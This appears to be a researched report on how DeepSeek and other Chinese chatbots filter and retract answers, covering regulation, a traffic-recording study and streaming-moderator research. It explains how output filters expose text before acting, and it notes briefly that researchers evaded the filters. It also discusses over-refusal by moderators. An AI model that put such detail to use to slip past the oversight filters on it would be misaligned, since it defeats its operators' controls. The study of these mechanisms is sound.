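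The measures cover DeepSeek's service because it is open to the mainland public, but Article 2 doesn't specify whether answers to users abroad, such as an English answer to a reporter in Germany, must meet the same requirements. The measures alone therefore don't explain why that reporter's answer disappeared.

### What the later standard adds

The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out more detailed requirements in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which was already available when the reporters ran their tests. Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025, after most of the deletions described here. DeepSeek was one of the many organisations that drafted it. Georgetown University's Center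 for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are.

The standard requires at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks, from inciting separatism to infringing copyright. It defines this output as the model's text before any other processing. The recommended test uses at least 1,000 questions, so a model could give unacceptable answers to 100 of them and still pass. Under the 2023 measures, the provider is still responsible for what it publishes, so it has a strong reason to catch the remaining bad answers outside the model.

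The standard also discourages companies from training a model to refuse everything political. In the recommended tests, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of those it is supposed to answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a model that refused every question about China would fail. A company might therefore train the model to discuss these subjects and rely on a filter for answers that go too far, although the standard contains no such instruction.

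Its rules on monitoring mostly concern what users type. Providers must check input with keywords, classification models or other means, and tell users that repeated illegal input can lead to suspension. They must also have enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, but the listed duties of those staff are following national policy and analysing complaints, not reading answers as they appear. Providers must address safety problems in the model through regular testing and further training.

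The standard's only explicit requirement to review generated text in operation applies to models that run on the user's own device, which need a security module that checks output with keyword lists or similar technology. The standard does not explicitly require a service like DeepSeek's app, where the model runs on the company's servers, to filter output in real time or delete displayed text. The provider can decide whether to hold an answer back while checking it, how quickly to act and what to tell the user.

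Providers do have to prepare material that such a filter could use. For safety assessments, the standard recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly, and classification models that cover all 31 risks. DeepSeek has not said whether its app uses the same tools.

### Does the app still delete answers?

Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* contains the latest dated report of a deletion, based on tests in November 2025. Its testers asked DeepSeek about labour rights in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The chatbot would start an answer, delete it mid-sentence and replace it with "I cannot answer this question." Deletions were therefore still happening ten months after the first wave of press reports, in the month the national standard took effect.

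DeepSeek later released a preview of a newer model, V4, on 24 April 2026 (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). There appears to be no reliable published test of whether the app still retracts answers when it runs V4.

Two sources from 2026 come close. In HRIC (2026), a June report by the campaign group Human Rights in China, questions about the Tiananmen massacre got only a stock apology. As with the similar result from early 2025, the app may have blocked the answer before showing any of it, or it may have deleted a displayed answer without the tester noticing. The group campaigns against Chinese censorship, so its report is again a lead rather than a controlled test.

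Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* covers an experiment with DeepSeek V4 Flash by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. The model either refused sensitive questions or gave answers more favourable to China, including the claim that there was no evidence the Uyghur detention camps existed. The experiment tested the model, not DeepSeek's app, so it can't show whether a filter still removes text from the screen. If V4 avoids these subjects more consistently than R1 did, users may see fewer deletions even if DeepSeek hasn't changed the filter.

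A new test could settle the question with fairly little effort. The tester would need to record the screen from the first prompt, note the date and the selected model, and ask each question many times in Chinese and English. The "Tank Man" question would be a good first choice because it contains so little that an input filter would catch.

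## What network traffic shows about five Chinese chatbots

The reporters who tested DeepSeek asked most questions once or twice and could see only what the app displayed. Ablove and colleagues asked five Chinese chatbots 240 questions each, repeated every question five times, and recorded both what the servers sent and what appeared on the page. They presented the results at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026. The recordings let them tell blocked questions from blocked answers, and the repeats give a first measure of how inconsistent the output filters were.

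### How the researchers ran the tests

The five services were Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. The researchers used DeepSeek's V3 model, which answers without writing out its reasoning first, rather than the R1 model that several reporters had tried.

Three experts on Chinese information controls helped compile 80 questions. Each question had English, Simplified Chinese (the mainland's script) and Traditional Chinese versions, making 240 in all. The tests ran from 9 to 16 March 2025, with at most one full run per service per day. Five runs of the 240 versions produced 1,200 chats per service and 6,000 in total.

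An automated browser opened a new chat for every question so that earlier questions could not influence the answer. It typed the question one character at a time, pausing as a person would, and saved the text shown on the page. Meanwhile, other software between the browser and the server decrypted and recorded the traffic, which was possible because the researchers controlled the browser. When the recorded answer differed from the one on the page, they searched the traffic for the message that caused the difference.

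The experts chose questions likely to trigger censorship, though the team also wanted some that would pass. The results therefore help compare the services on the same questions, but they can't show how often a filter interrupts requests for recipes or homework help.

The researchers ran their main tests from the United States. In a smaller test in February 2025, they used public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same blocking mechanisms. Input blocks were as consistent as in the main tests. This fits the suggestion that DeepSeek uses the same filter for everyone, but a proper test would also need a connection from mainland China.

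### Server-sent events and the signs of a block

All five services used the format defined in WHATWG's *Server-sent events*, a web standard in which each message is a few lines of plain text. A line starting with "data:" contains the content, an optional line starting with "event:" gives the message type, and a blank line ends the message. The browser then passes the message to the page's script without waiting for the next one.

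One example in the standard uses two types of message called "add" and "remove". The browser has no built-in behavior for these names, so the script has to define what each one does. A server can therefore send a page an instruction to remove something, as Kimi's did after some searches, but the format has no way to recall a message that has already arrived.

The format also affects how a server can report a block. Under the standard, the browser drops the connection unless the server first replies with status code 200, the web's usual code for success. A server that blocks an answer halfway through has already sent that code, so it must put the error in a later message. Qwen rejected forbidden questions before opening a stream and could return an ordinary error code, 400. DeepSeek and Kimi opened the stream first, so even chats they blocked at the input stage began with status code 200.

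The signs of an output block differed from service to service.

| Service | Sign in the traffic | Result on the page |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The stream ends with "content_filter" instead of "stop" | A stock sentence, sometimes after a glimpse of the answer |
| Kimi | An error called "kimi.completion.content-filter" | A stock sentence, sometimes after a glimpse of the answer |
| Qwen | An error called "data-inspection-failed", with the stage given as "output" | A security warning, sometimes after a glimpse of the answer |
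| Doubao | A refusal sentence in a single message, plus a pop-up sent over a second connection | The refusal sentence and the pop-up |
| Baidu-Chat | No error, and the complete answer arrives | Only the beginning of the answer |

DeepSeek's developer reference, *Chat Completions API*, defines "content_filter" to mean that "content was omitted due to a flag from our content filters". It has separate labels for an answer that reaches its maximum length and for a server that runs short of computing resources. The chat page also uses "stop" and "content_filter", which suggests that its labels have the same meanings. If so, an answer marked "content_filter" did not break off because of an overloaded server.

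The label shows that a filter intervened but not why, though. Qwen belongs to Alibaba, and Alibaba Cloud documents the same "data_inspection_failed" code for developers who use its models, with a request for a plan to rob a bank as the example. Someone who sees this code in a Qwen recording has to infer from the question and the text whether the reason was political.

Baidu-Chat was the hardest to diagnose because nothing in the stream marked an output block. Ablove and colleagues ruled out a slow browser by checking that the page repeatedly cut off answers to the same questions. In the slides for their talk, they compare the displayed and transmitted versions of an answer about Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution. The page displayed 28 words, which praised the move from an agricultural to an industrial civilisation. The traffic contained roughly 250 words, including a passage on how Mao had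 used the movement to consolidate his power.

Baidu-Chat halted that answer instead of displaying most of it and then deleting it, so this was not a retraction. The researchers count both halts and retractions as output blocks. They also report that answers from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi were only "sometimes" visible before an error replaced them. The number of output blocks is therefore an upper limit on the number of answers a user could have watched disappear.

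Qwen occasionally showed a pop-up warning about sensitive content but left the answer on screen. The traffic suggests that this happened because the server returned an error when the page requested follow-up questions to suggest.

### "Who is the leader of China?"

One of the 80 questions was "Who is the leader of China?" In the example Ablove and colleagues print, Qwen's input filter let the question through, and the model wrote two sentences identifying Xi Jinping as president and attributing his influence to his position in the Communist Party. Both sentences reached the browser in full.

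The page then replaced the answer with an error message, which first reported a problem connecting to the model and then warned that "output text data may contain inappropriate content". The recording rules out a network fault, since the connection had just delivered a complete answer, but a user who read only the first half of the message would blame the network.

The answer contained nothing controversial. Like the "Tank Man" question, this question includes no sensitive name, but any correct answer must include one. A filter that reacts to Xi's name would therefore let the question through and stop the answer. Reporters had already found that DeepSeek's app immediately blocked questions that mentioned Xi.

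When asked the same question, DeepSeek blocked the answer in at least four of the five runs in each language. Kimi blocked the question itself in Simplified Chinese but not in Traditional Chinese, although the two versions ask the same thing in different characters.

### How many questions each service blocked

The next table counts every question that a service blocked in at least one of the five runs, at any stage.

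| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

All five companies operate under the same Chinese rules, yet Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao, so the rules evidently leave companies considerable choice in how they comply. A service that blocks few questions may still withhold information, because its model may avoid a subject without a filter. The researchers recorded these aligned refusals separately.

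Counting every question blocked at least once also overstates how often a user would be blocked. DeepSeek blocked 88 of the 240 questions (37 per cent) at some point during the week. But it blocked only 230 of the 1,200 chats (19 per cent), which is closer to what a person asking one of these questions once would have faced. Baidu-Chat blocked 78 per cent of the questions at least once and 42 per cent of the chats.

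Language made little difference to DeepSeek's total on this larger set of questions. In the newsroom tests, Deutsche Welle had seen mostly English answers disappear, while Radio Free Asia had seen a Chinese one disappear.

Language did affect which questions the services refused to accept. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each blocked exactly the same inputs in the two Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty when asked in English but usually answered both in full when asked in Chinese.

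All the services except Baidu-Chat rejected "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both Chinese scripts. They also rejected "What does 'May 35th' mean?" The term means 4 June, counting on from 31 May.

### Blocked questions and blocked answers

DeepSeek and Baidu-Chat mostly blocked answers, which made up 62.2 and 78.6 per cent of their blocks respectively. Qwen and Doubao mostly blocked questions, at 74 and 88.7 per cent. Kimi blocked 203 answers, a little over half its total blocks, and stopped another 121 chats after a web search but before the first word of the answer. These proportions may help explain why DeepSeek became the best-known case of disappearing answers, though its sudden popularity in January 2025 surely mattered more.

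The paper describes 143 DeepSeek blocks, spread over 70 questions, as input blocks, but they must be output blocks. It gives the share of output blocks as 62.2 per cent of DeepSeek's 230 blocks, which is 143. It also reports that DeepSeek blocked the same inputs in all five runs, so 70 questions blocked at the input would have produced 350 blocks. The remaining 87 blocks belong to the input and search stages combined.

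DeepSeek has described part of the system that may have produced the retractions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical paper on its reasoning model, confirms that the official service uses an external "risk control system" in addition to the model's training. The paper includes the instructions for a language model that reviews answers. This reviewer receives the user's question and the response, and checks the response against a numbered list of standards, one of which requires compliance with local policies, laws and regulations. It writes a detailed analysis and names the standard the response breaks, or returns −1 if it breaks none.

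A reviewer of this kind needs some of the answer before it can begin and time to write its analysis, so its verdict would probably come late. Ablove and colleagues tested V3, not R1, so the match with their recordings is plausible but unconfirmed.

DeepSeek now offers developers a similar optional check that reviews both the input and the output. The API counts the review's tokens as output, which suggests that this check also uses a language model.

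### Why a question could fail one day and pass the next

If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input stage in one run, it blocked that question in all five runs. Baidu-Chat was the exception, but it used an input block only once all week.

Output blocks were far less regular. Of 349 questions whose answers a service blocked at least once, only 29 lost their answers in all five runs. (The total can exceed 240 because the researchers counted each service separately.)

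A little arithmetic shows why a low number like this is unsurprising. Suppose a service blocks the answer to a certain question with probability *p* each time, and that one run has no effect on the next. Then

- the probability of a block in all five runs is *p*⁵, and
- the probability of at least one block is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵.

With *p* = 0.6, the chance that all five attempts are blocked is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8 per cent, and the chance that at least one is blocked is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 per cent. About 91 per cent of the time, a tester who asks the question five times will see some attempts blocked and others not, even though the company has changed nothing during the week.

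The observed share, 29 out of 349, is 8.3 per cent, close to 7.8, but the services didn't necessarily block every sensitive answer with probability 0.6. On average, DeepSeek blocked its answers to the 70 questions in only two runs out of five. It blocked its answers to nine of them in every run, which accounts for 45 of the 143 blocks. The other 61 questions account for the remaining 98, or about 1.6 each. So DeepSeek seems to have blocked its answers to a few questions almost every time and usually let its answers to many more stand.

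Ablove and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model writes. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", the model writes the sensitive name every time, while its answer to a broader question may not mention anything forbidden. This probably explains most of the difference, as with DeepSeek's two answers about the Great Firewall, but a filter that sometimes fails or responds too late would also produce mixed results. Telling these causes apart would require running the same answer through the filter many times, which only the company can easily do.

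The calculation also applies to answers that stayed on screen at the second attempt in the newsroom tests, such as the one about funding Tibetan protests. If *p* is 0.6, a user who asks again after a deletion has a 40 per cent chance of keeping the next answer and a 64 per cent chance of keeping at least one of the next two. A reporter who asks only once would have a 40 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the app permits an answer it usually deletes.

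The paper's counts of consistently blocked questions for the individual services are 13, 9, 8 and 2, which add up to 32, not the 29 it reports. The difference hardly affects the result, since 32 out of 349 is still only 9 per cent.

A more serious problem is that the paper's figures for Baidu-Chat contradict each other. According to the text, the service blocked 396 answers to 82 questions. Each question was asked five times, so there could be at most 410 blocks, and at least 68 of the questions must have been blocked every time. The paper puts that number at 13. The number of questions is more likely to be the mistake, because the same sentence also gives 82 for Kimi. The researchers have published their raw recordings, so anyone who needs the exact figures can recount them.

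### More blocked answers after a web search

The researchers left web search on throughout, which allowed the services to search but did not require it. Qwen completed a search in 98 per cent of the chats that passed its input filter, while DeepSeek did so in only about 15 per cent.

DeepSeek's output filter blocked 73.5 per cent of the chats in which the model completed a search, compared with 11.7 per cent of those in which it skipped the search. Search results could well cause such a gap by giving the model foreign reporting to summarise, or news of recent events such as the Jiangyou protest.

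However, DeepSeek determined when to search, and it may have searched mainly for questions about recent or disputed events, which would have led to more blocks anyway. The sites it found don't show whether searching itself increased blocking. DeepSeek blocked 28 of the 33 chats (85 per cent) whose results included Wikipedia, compared with about 78 per cent of all chats with a completed search. An experiment could test the effect of searching by asking the same questions with search forced on and then switched off.

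These percentages also conflict with DeepSeek's total. Applied to the number of chats in each group, they imply roughly 230 output blocks, but the other figures give 143. If the 11.7 per cent rate for chats without a search is right, those chats had about 110 blocks, which leaves 33 for the searched chats, a rate of 20 per cent. If the 73.5 per cent rate for searched chats is right instead, the rate without a search falls to about 2 per cent. Searched chats have the higher block rate in both cases, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

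Kimi's output blocks were also more common in chats where it searched (19.9 per cent) than in those where it did not (9.1 per cent). Qwen's were less common when it searched (5.3 per cent, against 20 per cent when it did not), but it skipped the search so rarely that the 20 per cent figure is based on about 20 chats.

### The withdrawn text had already reached the user's device

Ablove and colleagues found that, in every service, the server had already sent part or all of the answer by the time the answer was blocked. Software on the user's machine that records the connection could therefore keep the text even after it was cleared from the page.

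The slides by Ablove and colleagues show one such answer from Qwen, to the prompt "Tell me about mass surveillance in China." The server first sent search results, including pages from Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and MIT Technology Review. It then sent the answer a few words per message, including a passage on arbitrary detentions in Xinjiang. The answer stopped mid-sentence while describing the density of cameras in Chinese cities, and the error message followed. The page ended up showing only a content warning, but the browser had received the links and several paragraphs.

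To estimate how much of each answer leaked this way, the researchers compared the token lengths of blocked and successful answers. Blocked answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as successful ones, though DeepSeek's varied widely. Kimi's were noticeably shorter. Baidu-Chat sent the full answer even when it was blocked, and Doubao had too few output blocks to compare.

The comparison is indirect because nobody knows how long a blocked answer would have been. If sensitive questions tend to get longer answers, a blocked answer could match the average length and still lack its final third. But the Qwen example suggests that a good deal of substance got through, and Deutsche Welle's reporter had seen DeepSeek finish long answers before deleting them.

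If a service blocked a chat after the search, it had already sent the complete list of links. Kimi sent an average of 27 links per question, Baidu-Chat 23.6 and DeepSeek 18. The sites that appeared most often across the five services included seven that China's national firewall blocks, among them Wikipedia and the New York Times.

The researchers also evaded the filters, eventually getting a relevant answer to every question that the input and output filters had blocked.

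Ablove and colleagues warn that the leaks may not last, and the companies may since have closed some of them. The services were already changing during the study. Baidu-Chat, for instance, began to offer DeepSeek's models alongside its own. DeepSeek has since replaced the model in the study and now lists only two models for developers, V4 Pro and Flash. The percentages describe the five products during one week in March 2025, and a current user could encounter a different model, a different filter or both.

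## How much text appears before a filter acts

All five Chinese chatbots sent at least part of an answer to the user's browser before blocking it. Their operators could have held the text until a filter had checked it, but users would have waited longer for the first words. Any operator that streams answers has to weigh this delay against exposed text, meaning objectionable text that the user can read before the app withdraws it.

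### Three ways to release an answer

Suppose a model writes a 500-token answer at 50 tokens per second, and the output filter takes half a second per check. These figures don't describe any particular product.

The operator could check the whole answer before showing any of it. If the filter finds a problem, the user sees only a refusal, and the app has nothing to withdraw. But the operator gives up streaming, so users wait longer for longer answers. If the model takes 10 seconds to write an answer and the filter takes another 0.5 seconds to check it, the answer appears after 10.5 seconds.

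Under a buffered policy, the server collects the text in pieces and sends each piece once it has passed the filter. With pieces of 100 tokens, the model finishes the first piece after 2 seconds and the user sees it after 2.5. The model keeps writing while the filter works, so the last piece arrives only half a second after the model finishes. A piece that fails never reaches the screen, but any earlier pieces are already displayed, so the system may still retract them.

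With asynchronous filtering, the app displays each token as it arrives, and the filter checks the text in parallel. The filter adds no delay, but its result comes after the text is on the screen. In this example, up to 125 tokens of objectionable text could appear before the app reacts.

| Release policy | Wait for the first words | Objectionable text on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer first | 10.5 seconds | None, if the filter detects it |
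| Check pieces of 100 tokens before display | 2.5 seconds | None from the piece that fails, but earlier pieces are visible |
| Display at once, check in parallel | Almost none | Up to 125 tokens |

Buffering can add much less than 2.5 seconds of delay if the pieces are short and the checks are fast. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the delay by simulating the release of test answers averaging 160 tokens, each split into 16 pieces of about 10 tokens. Each check took 36 milliseconds, so the filter added 576 milliseconds if the model paused during every check. If the model kept writing during the checks, only the last check kept the user waiting, so the filter added 36 milliseconds at speeds of 20 to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the model wrote faster than the filter could check, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

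In the same simulation, checking the whole answer once also added 36 milliseconds, but that figure excludes the time the model takes to write the answer. At 40 tokens per second, a user would wait about 4 seconds to see the first word of a 160-token answer, compared with roughly 0.3 seconds under the buffered policy. A deployed buffered system would probably take longer than 0.3 seconds, since most sentences are longer than ten tokens and the simulation used an average time for every check.

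### Calculating the worst case

The figure of 125 tokens comes from a short calculation. Let *k* be the number of tokens between checks, *r* the number of tokens the model writes per second, *l* the classifier's delay in seconds, and *n* the network delay, which is the time the text and the verdict spend travelling between the operator's server and the classifier.

In the worst case, the objectionable passage begins immediately after a check.

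1. The model writes *k* tokens before the next check begins, and the app displays them all.
2. The check and the network take *l* + *n* seconds. Meanwhile the model writes another *r*(*l* + *n*) tokens, which the app also displays.
3. The verdict arrives, the server stops the stream and the app removes the text.

The exposed text is therefore at most

*k* + *r*(*l* + *n*) tokens.

With *k* = 100, *r* = 50 and *l* + *n* = 0.5 seconds, this is 100 + 25 = 125 tokens. If the passage is equally likely to begin anywhere between two checks, the average is about 75. The user's internet connection doesn't affect the result as long as it carries both the text and the removal instruction, because it delays both equally.

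To keep all 125 tokens off the screen, the operator needs a hold-back buffer, which keeps the most recent stretch of text hidden until the filter has checked it. At 50 tokens per second, a 125-token buffer makes the display run 2.5 seconds behind the model. (The same kind of buffer can hide text that a model discards with a reset token, a special symbol for abandoning its own draft.)

With the same checks, a faster model exposes more text but needs a shorter hold-back delay. At 200 tokens per second, the exposure rises to 200 tokens and the delay falls to 1 second. More frequent checks reduce both. Checking every 10 tokens at the original speed cuts the exposure to 35 tokens and the delay to 0.7 seconds, but the operator has to run ten times as many checks.

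The calculation holds only if the filter detects the violation at the first check that covers its start. If the filter detects it two checks later, the exposure grows by 200 tokens, to 325. Buffering makes retractions rarer, but in this case a 125-token buffer would let 200 tokens through and the app would still have to retract text.

In Deutsche Welle's test, DeepSeek's long English answers disappeared within two seconds of completion, which would fit a filter whose decisive check came at the end. In that case, *k* was as long as the answer, and no practical buffer would have hidden the text without withholding the whole answer.

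### Azure's two streaming modes

Developers on Microsoft's Azure cloud can choose between buffered display and asynchronous filtering. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, buffering is the default. Azure collects some text, runs the filter on it, and sends the developer's app either the text or an error. It repeats this until the answer ends, so the text arrives in chunks instead of token by token.

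Streaming text in large chunks can make a chatbot feel sluggish. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, describes Azure's streaming as "slow and in big chunks" and relays some users' reports that switching to the asynchronous filter fixes the problem. Some developers may therefore choose late filtering just to make the display smoother.

In the asynchronous mode, Azure sends every token immediately and stops the stream when the filter flags a violation. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will flag violating content within about 1,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token in English, that is about 250 tokens, or a long paragraph. If the model generates 50 tokens per second, an app that held back this much text would run 5 seconds behind it, which would undo most of the benefit of streaming.

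The guarantee covers only the warning, because the developer's app has to remove the text. Microsoft tells developers who use this mode to "implement content redaction in your application to remove already-displayed content". In its troubleshooting advice, Microsoft describes the system as "working as designed" if objectionable text appears briefly before the filter flags it. A retraction in such an app is therefore an expected part of asynchronous filtering. Such retractions resemble what Copilot's users saw, but the guide is for outside developers and doesn't mention Copilot.

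One of the guide's examples comes close to the 1,000-character limit. A user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the server starts streaming them. The filter's first message about the lyrics covers about 990 characters already sent and flags no hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. Another message about the same characters then flags "protected material", Microsoft's label for known text such as song lyrics, and the stream ends with the label "content_filter". Different classifiers can evidently return results for the same passage in separate messages, so a passage can still be removed after one message clears it.

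In one example, a user asks "What is color?" and the answer passes the filter. The server marks the answer as finished with the label "stop", and the last filter message arrives afterwards. An answer could therefore disappear even after it is complete. An app that stopped listening after receiving "stop" could also miss a late warning and leave a flagged passage on the screen.

Each filter message includes a number called "check_offset", which shows how far the checks have reached. Microsoft suggests that developers monitor it. They could use it, for example, to display unchecked text in grey or to keep that text hidden, which would turn the asynchronous mode back into a buffered one.

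Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for any app that can't remove text after displaying it. It suggests the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal programming tools and creative writing assistants. If the filter flags copyrighted text after Azure has sent it, that text may fall outside the Customer Copyright Commitment, under which Microsoft defends customers against some copyright claims.

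According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the asynchronous mode was in October 2024 a preview for customers whom Microsoft had approved to modify their filters. By April 2026, it was a finished feature that any customer could select, and the limit was still about 1,000 characters.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a similar choice to developers running language models on its Bedrock service. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default "synchronous" mode that buffers one or more chunks of the response and checks them before release. AWS says this adds some delay but is more accurate. Developers can choose an asynchronous mode instead, so on both clouds late filtering happens only if a developer selects it.

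### Why an unfinished answer is hard to judge

A filter often can't recognise a violation from the opening words of a passage, because their meaning depends on what follows. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions, although many of its likely continuations would.

An answer can also become harmful partway through. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then, at the word "However", turns into a step-by-step guide for people determined to do it anyway. A filter that checked only the opening could reasonably have approved it. The opposite mistake is to stop a harmless answer at an alarming word, as Copilot may have done with its definition of "gyatt".

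Moderation classifiers are usually trained on complete texts, so they can perform badly on fragments. Li and colleagues trained several classifiers on complete answers and then ran them on answers that grew one token at a time. One, with 7 billion parameters, still caught 98 per cent of the harmful answers, but it wrongly flagged 37 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 7 per cent when it read complete answers. A much smaller model's false alarm rate rose from 3 to 9 per cent.

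Frequent checks also give a filter more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a filter wrongly flags a harmless fragment once in 1,000 checks and its errors are independent. If it checks a 300-token answer after every token, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. The actual probability would be lower, because neighbouring fragments share nearly all their text and their errors are therefore correlated. False alarms are still a serious enough problem that some filters stop an answer only after several warnings.

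### Streaming moderators and how well they work

A streaming moderator is a classifier built to judge an answer that is still unfinished. Researchers often summarise its accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the moderator flags. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

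If a test contains 100 harmful answers and a moderator flags 90 of them along with 30 harmless ones, its precision is 75 per cent, its recall is 90 per cent and its F1 score is about 82 per cent. The F1 score doesn't show whether missed cases or false alarms are more common, so the two need separate figures. It also doesn't show how much text appeared before the moderator acted.

Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), which judges every token as it arrives. To label individual words in about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers for training, they had a language model label each sentence, then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and left words such as prepositions unmarked. This method is crude because it would mark "kitchen" as harmful in any sentence about making a weapon in a kitchen, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss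 nuances.

During training, SCM also learned to judge complete answers, with a penalty for calling an answer harmful without finding any harmful words in it. In use, it stops an answer once the number of suspicious tokens reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold from one token to ten increased precision from about 84 to 98 per cent but reduced recall from about 99 to 91 per cent. An operator can therefore set the threshold higher to get fewer false alarms or lower to miss fewer harmful answers.

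The 7-billion-parameter version of SCM missed 2.8 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly stopped 2.3 per cent of harmless ones. To flag a harmful answer, SCM needed on average the first 18 per cent of its tokens. Harmful answers in the collection averaged about 400 words, so a user might have seen very roughly 75 words, not all of them objectionable, before SCM flagged the answer. The test answers came from the same collection as the training data, so SCM may do worse on unfamiliar material.

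SentGuard, the filter in the simulation of buffered display, waits for the end of each sentence because a whole sentence is easier to interpret than a few words. Yu and colleagues trained it on 62,000 complete and partial conversations, with extra examples cut off near the point where an answer first became harmful. On one test set, the final version caught 83 per cent of harmful answers by the end of the first sentence, compared with 54 per cent for a version trained only on complete conversations.

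Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5 per cent of harmful answers within two sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.41 per cent of harmless answers at some point, with rates ranging from about 4.5 to 15 per cent between test sets. Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the answer, not the start of the harmful passage. SentGuard also reads the user's question, so a dangerous question followed by a cooperative first sentence may often be enough to trigger it, even if the harmful text hasn't begun.

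Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard-Stream on answers labeled at the token where the text first becomes harmful. Kavumba and colleagues instead trained their moderator, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful an unfinished answer is likely to become.

1. Four language models each wrote four continuations of the unfinished answer, giving sixteen possible endings.
2. A safety classifier gave each completed answer a score *s* between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful).
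3. The average, (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₆)/16, became the score that StreamGuard had to predict from the unfinished answer.

If twelve endings score 1 and four score 0, the unfinished answer gets their average, 0.75. The endings are necessary only for training. In use, StreamGuard estimates the average directly from the text so far.

StreamGuard had an average F1 score of 81.9 on six test sets, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream in its strict setting. A related classifier that read complete answers scored 83.6, so StreamGuard still lost some accuracy by judging unfinished text. On a separate set of 813 harmful answers, StreamGuard missed 4.9 per cent and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 7.9 per cent, a difference of about 24 answers. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, and Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent.

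Kavumba and colleagues found that StreamGuard flagged 92.6 per cent of the 813 answers by the end of the first harmful sentence, compared with 89.9 per cent for Qwen3Guard-Stream. A user of an app with asynchronous filtering could still have read most of that sentence. When the researchers trained StreamGuard on the worst of the sixteen scores instead of the average, it missed only 3.8 per cent of harmful answers, but its false alarm rate rose to 6.8 per cent.

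StreamGuard's advantage over Qwen3Guard needs confirmation from other tests. The 813 test answers came from the Qwen3Guard project, as did the classifier that scored the sixteen endings, so StreamGuard was trained partly on the definition of harm used by the project that supplied the test.

| Moderator | When it checks | What it learned from | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM | Every token | 29,000 answers with labels on individual words | 2.8% | 2.3% |
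| SentGuard | Every sentence | 62,000 complete and partial conversations | 9.5% not caught within two sentences | 7.41% |
| StreamGuard | Every token | Average harm of sixteen possible endings | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Every token | Labels at the point where an answer becomes harmful | 7.9% | 4.6% |

Only StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream were evaluated on the same tests for these figures. SCM has lower error rates, but its test may have been easier, so it isn't necessarily the best of the four.

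The moderators in Kavumba and colleagues' speed test took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. If a moderator checks every token at 50 tokens per second and takes 9.5 milliseconds per check, the exposure formula gives about 1.5 tokens, excluding network delay. Checks this fast add very little exposed text, so the amount depends almost entirely on how soon the moderator detects a problem.

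Most retractions can be mistaken even when a filter's false alarm rate is low, because harmful answers are rare in ordinary use. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, a filter with StreamGuard's error rates would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful answers in every 100,000, but it would also flag about 4,500 harmless ones. About 98 per cent of the flagged answers would be harmless. The real share should be lower, because the 4.5 per cent false alarm rate was measured on harmless answers that researchers chose for their resemblance to harmful ones.

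### Does missing context cause over-blocking?

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that streaming moderators block too much because they act before the rest of the answer is available. In the paper's example, a moderator may stop an answer at "overdose" in the phrase "how to overdose", even if the passage is about preventing overdoses.

In one test, GPT-4o answered questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, while the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream monitored the answers. The over-refusal rate, the share of harmless questions that ended in a block or refusal, was 28.37 per cent. It was still 17.09 per cent with a Qwen3Guard model of the same size that read the complete question and answer. Missing context may therefore explain some of the over-blocking, but a small model makes many mistakes even with the full text.

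FreoStream adds a second check to the streaming moderator. When the moderator flags a token, another copy of the model predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about the likely full text and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". FreoStream reduced the over-refusal rate from 28.37 to 7.20 per cent. Without the second check, the rate was 28.71 per cent, so the check accounts for essentially all of the improvement.

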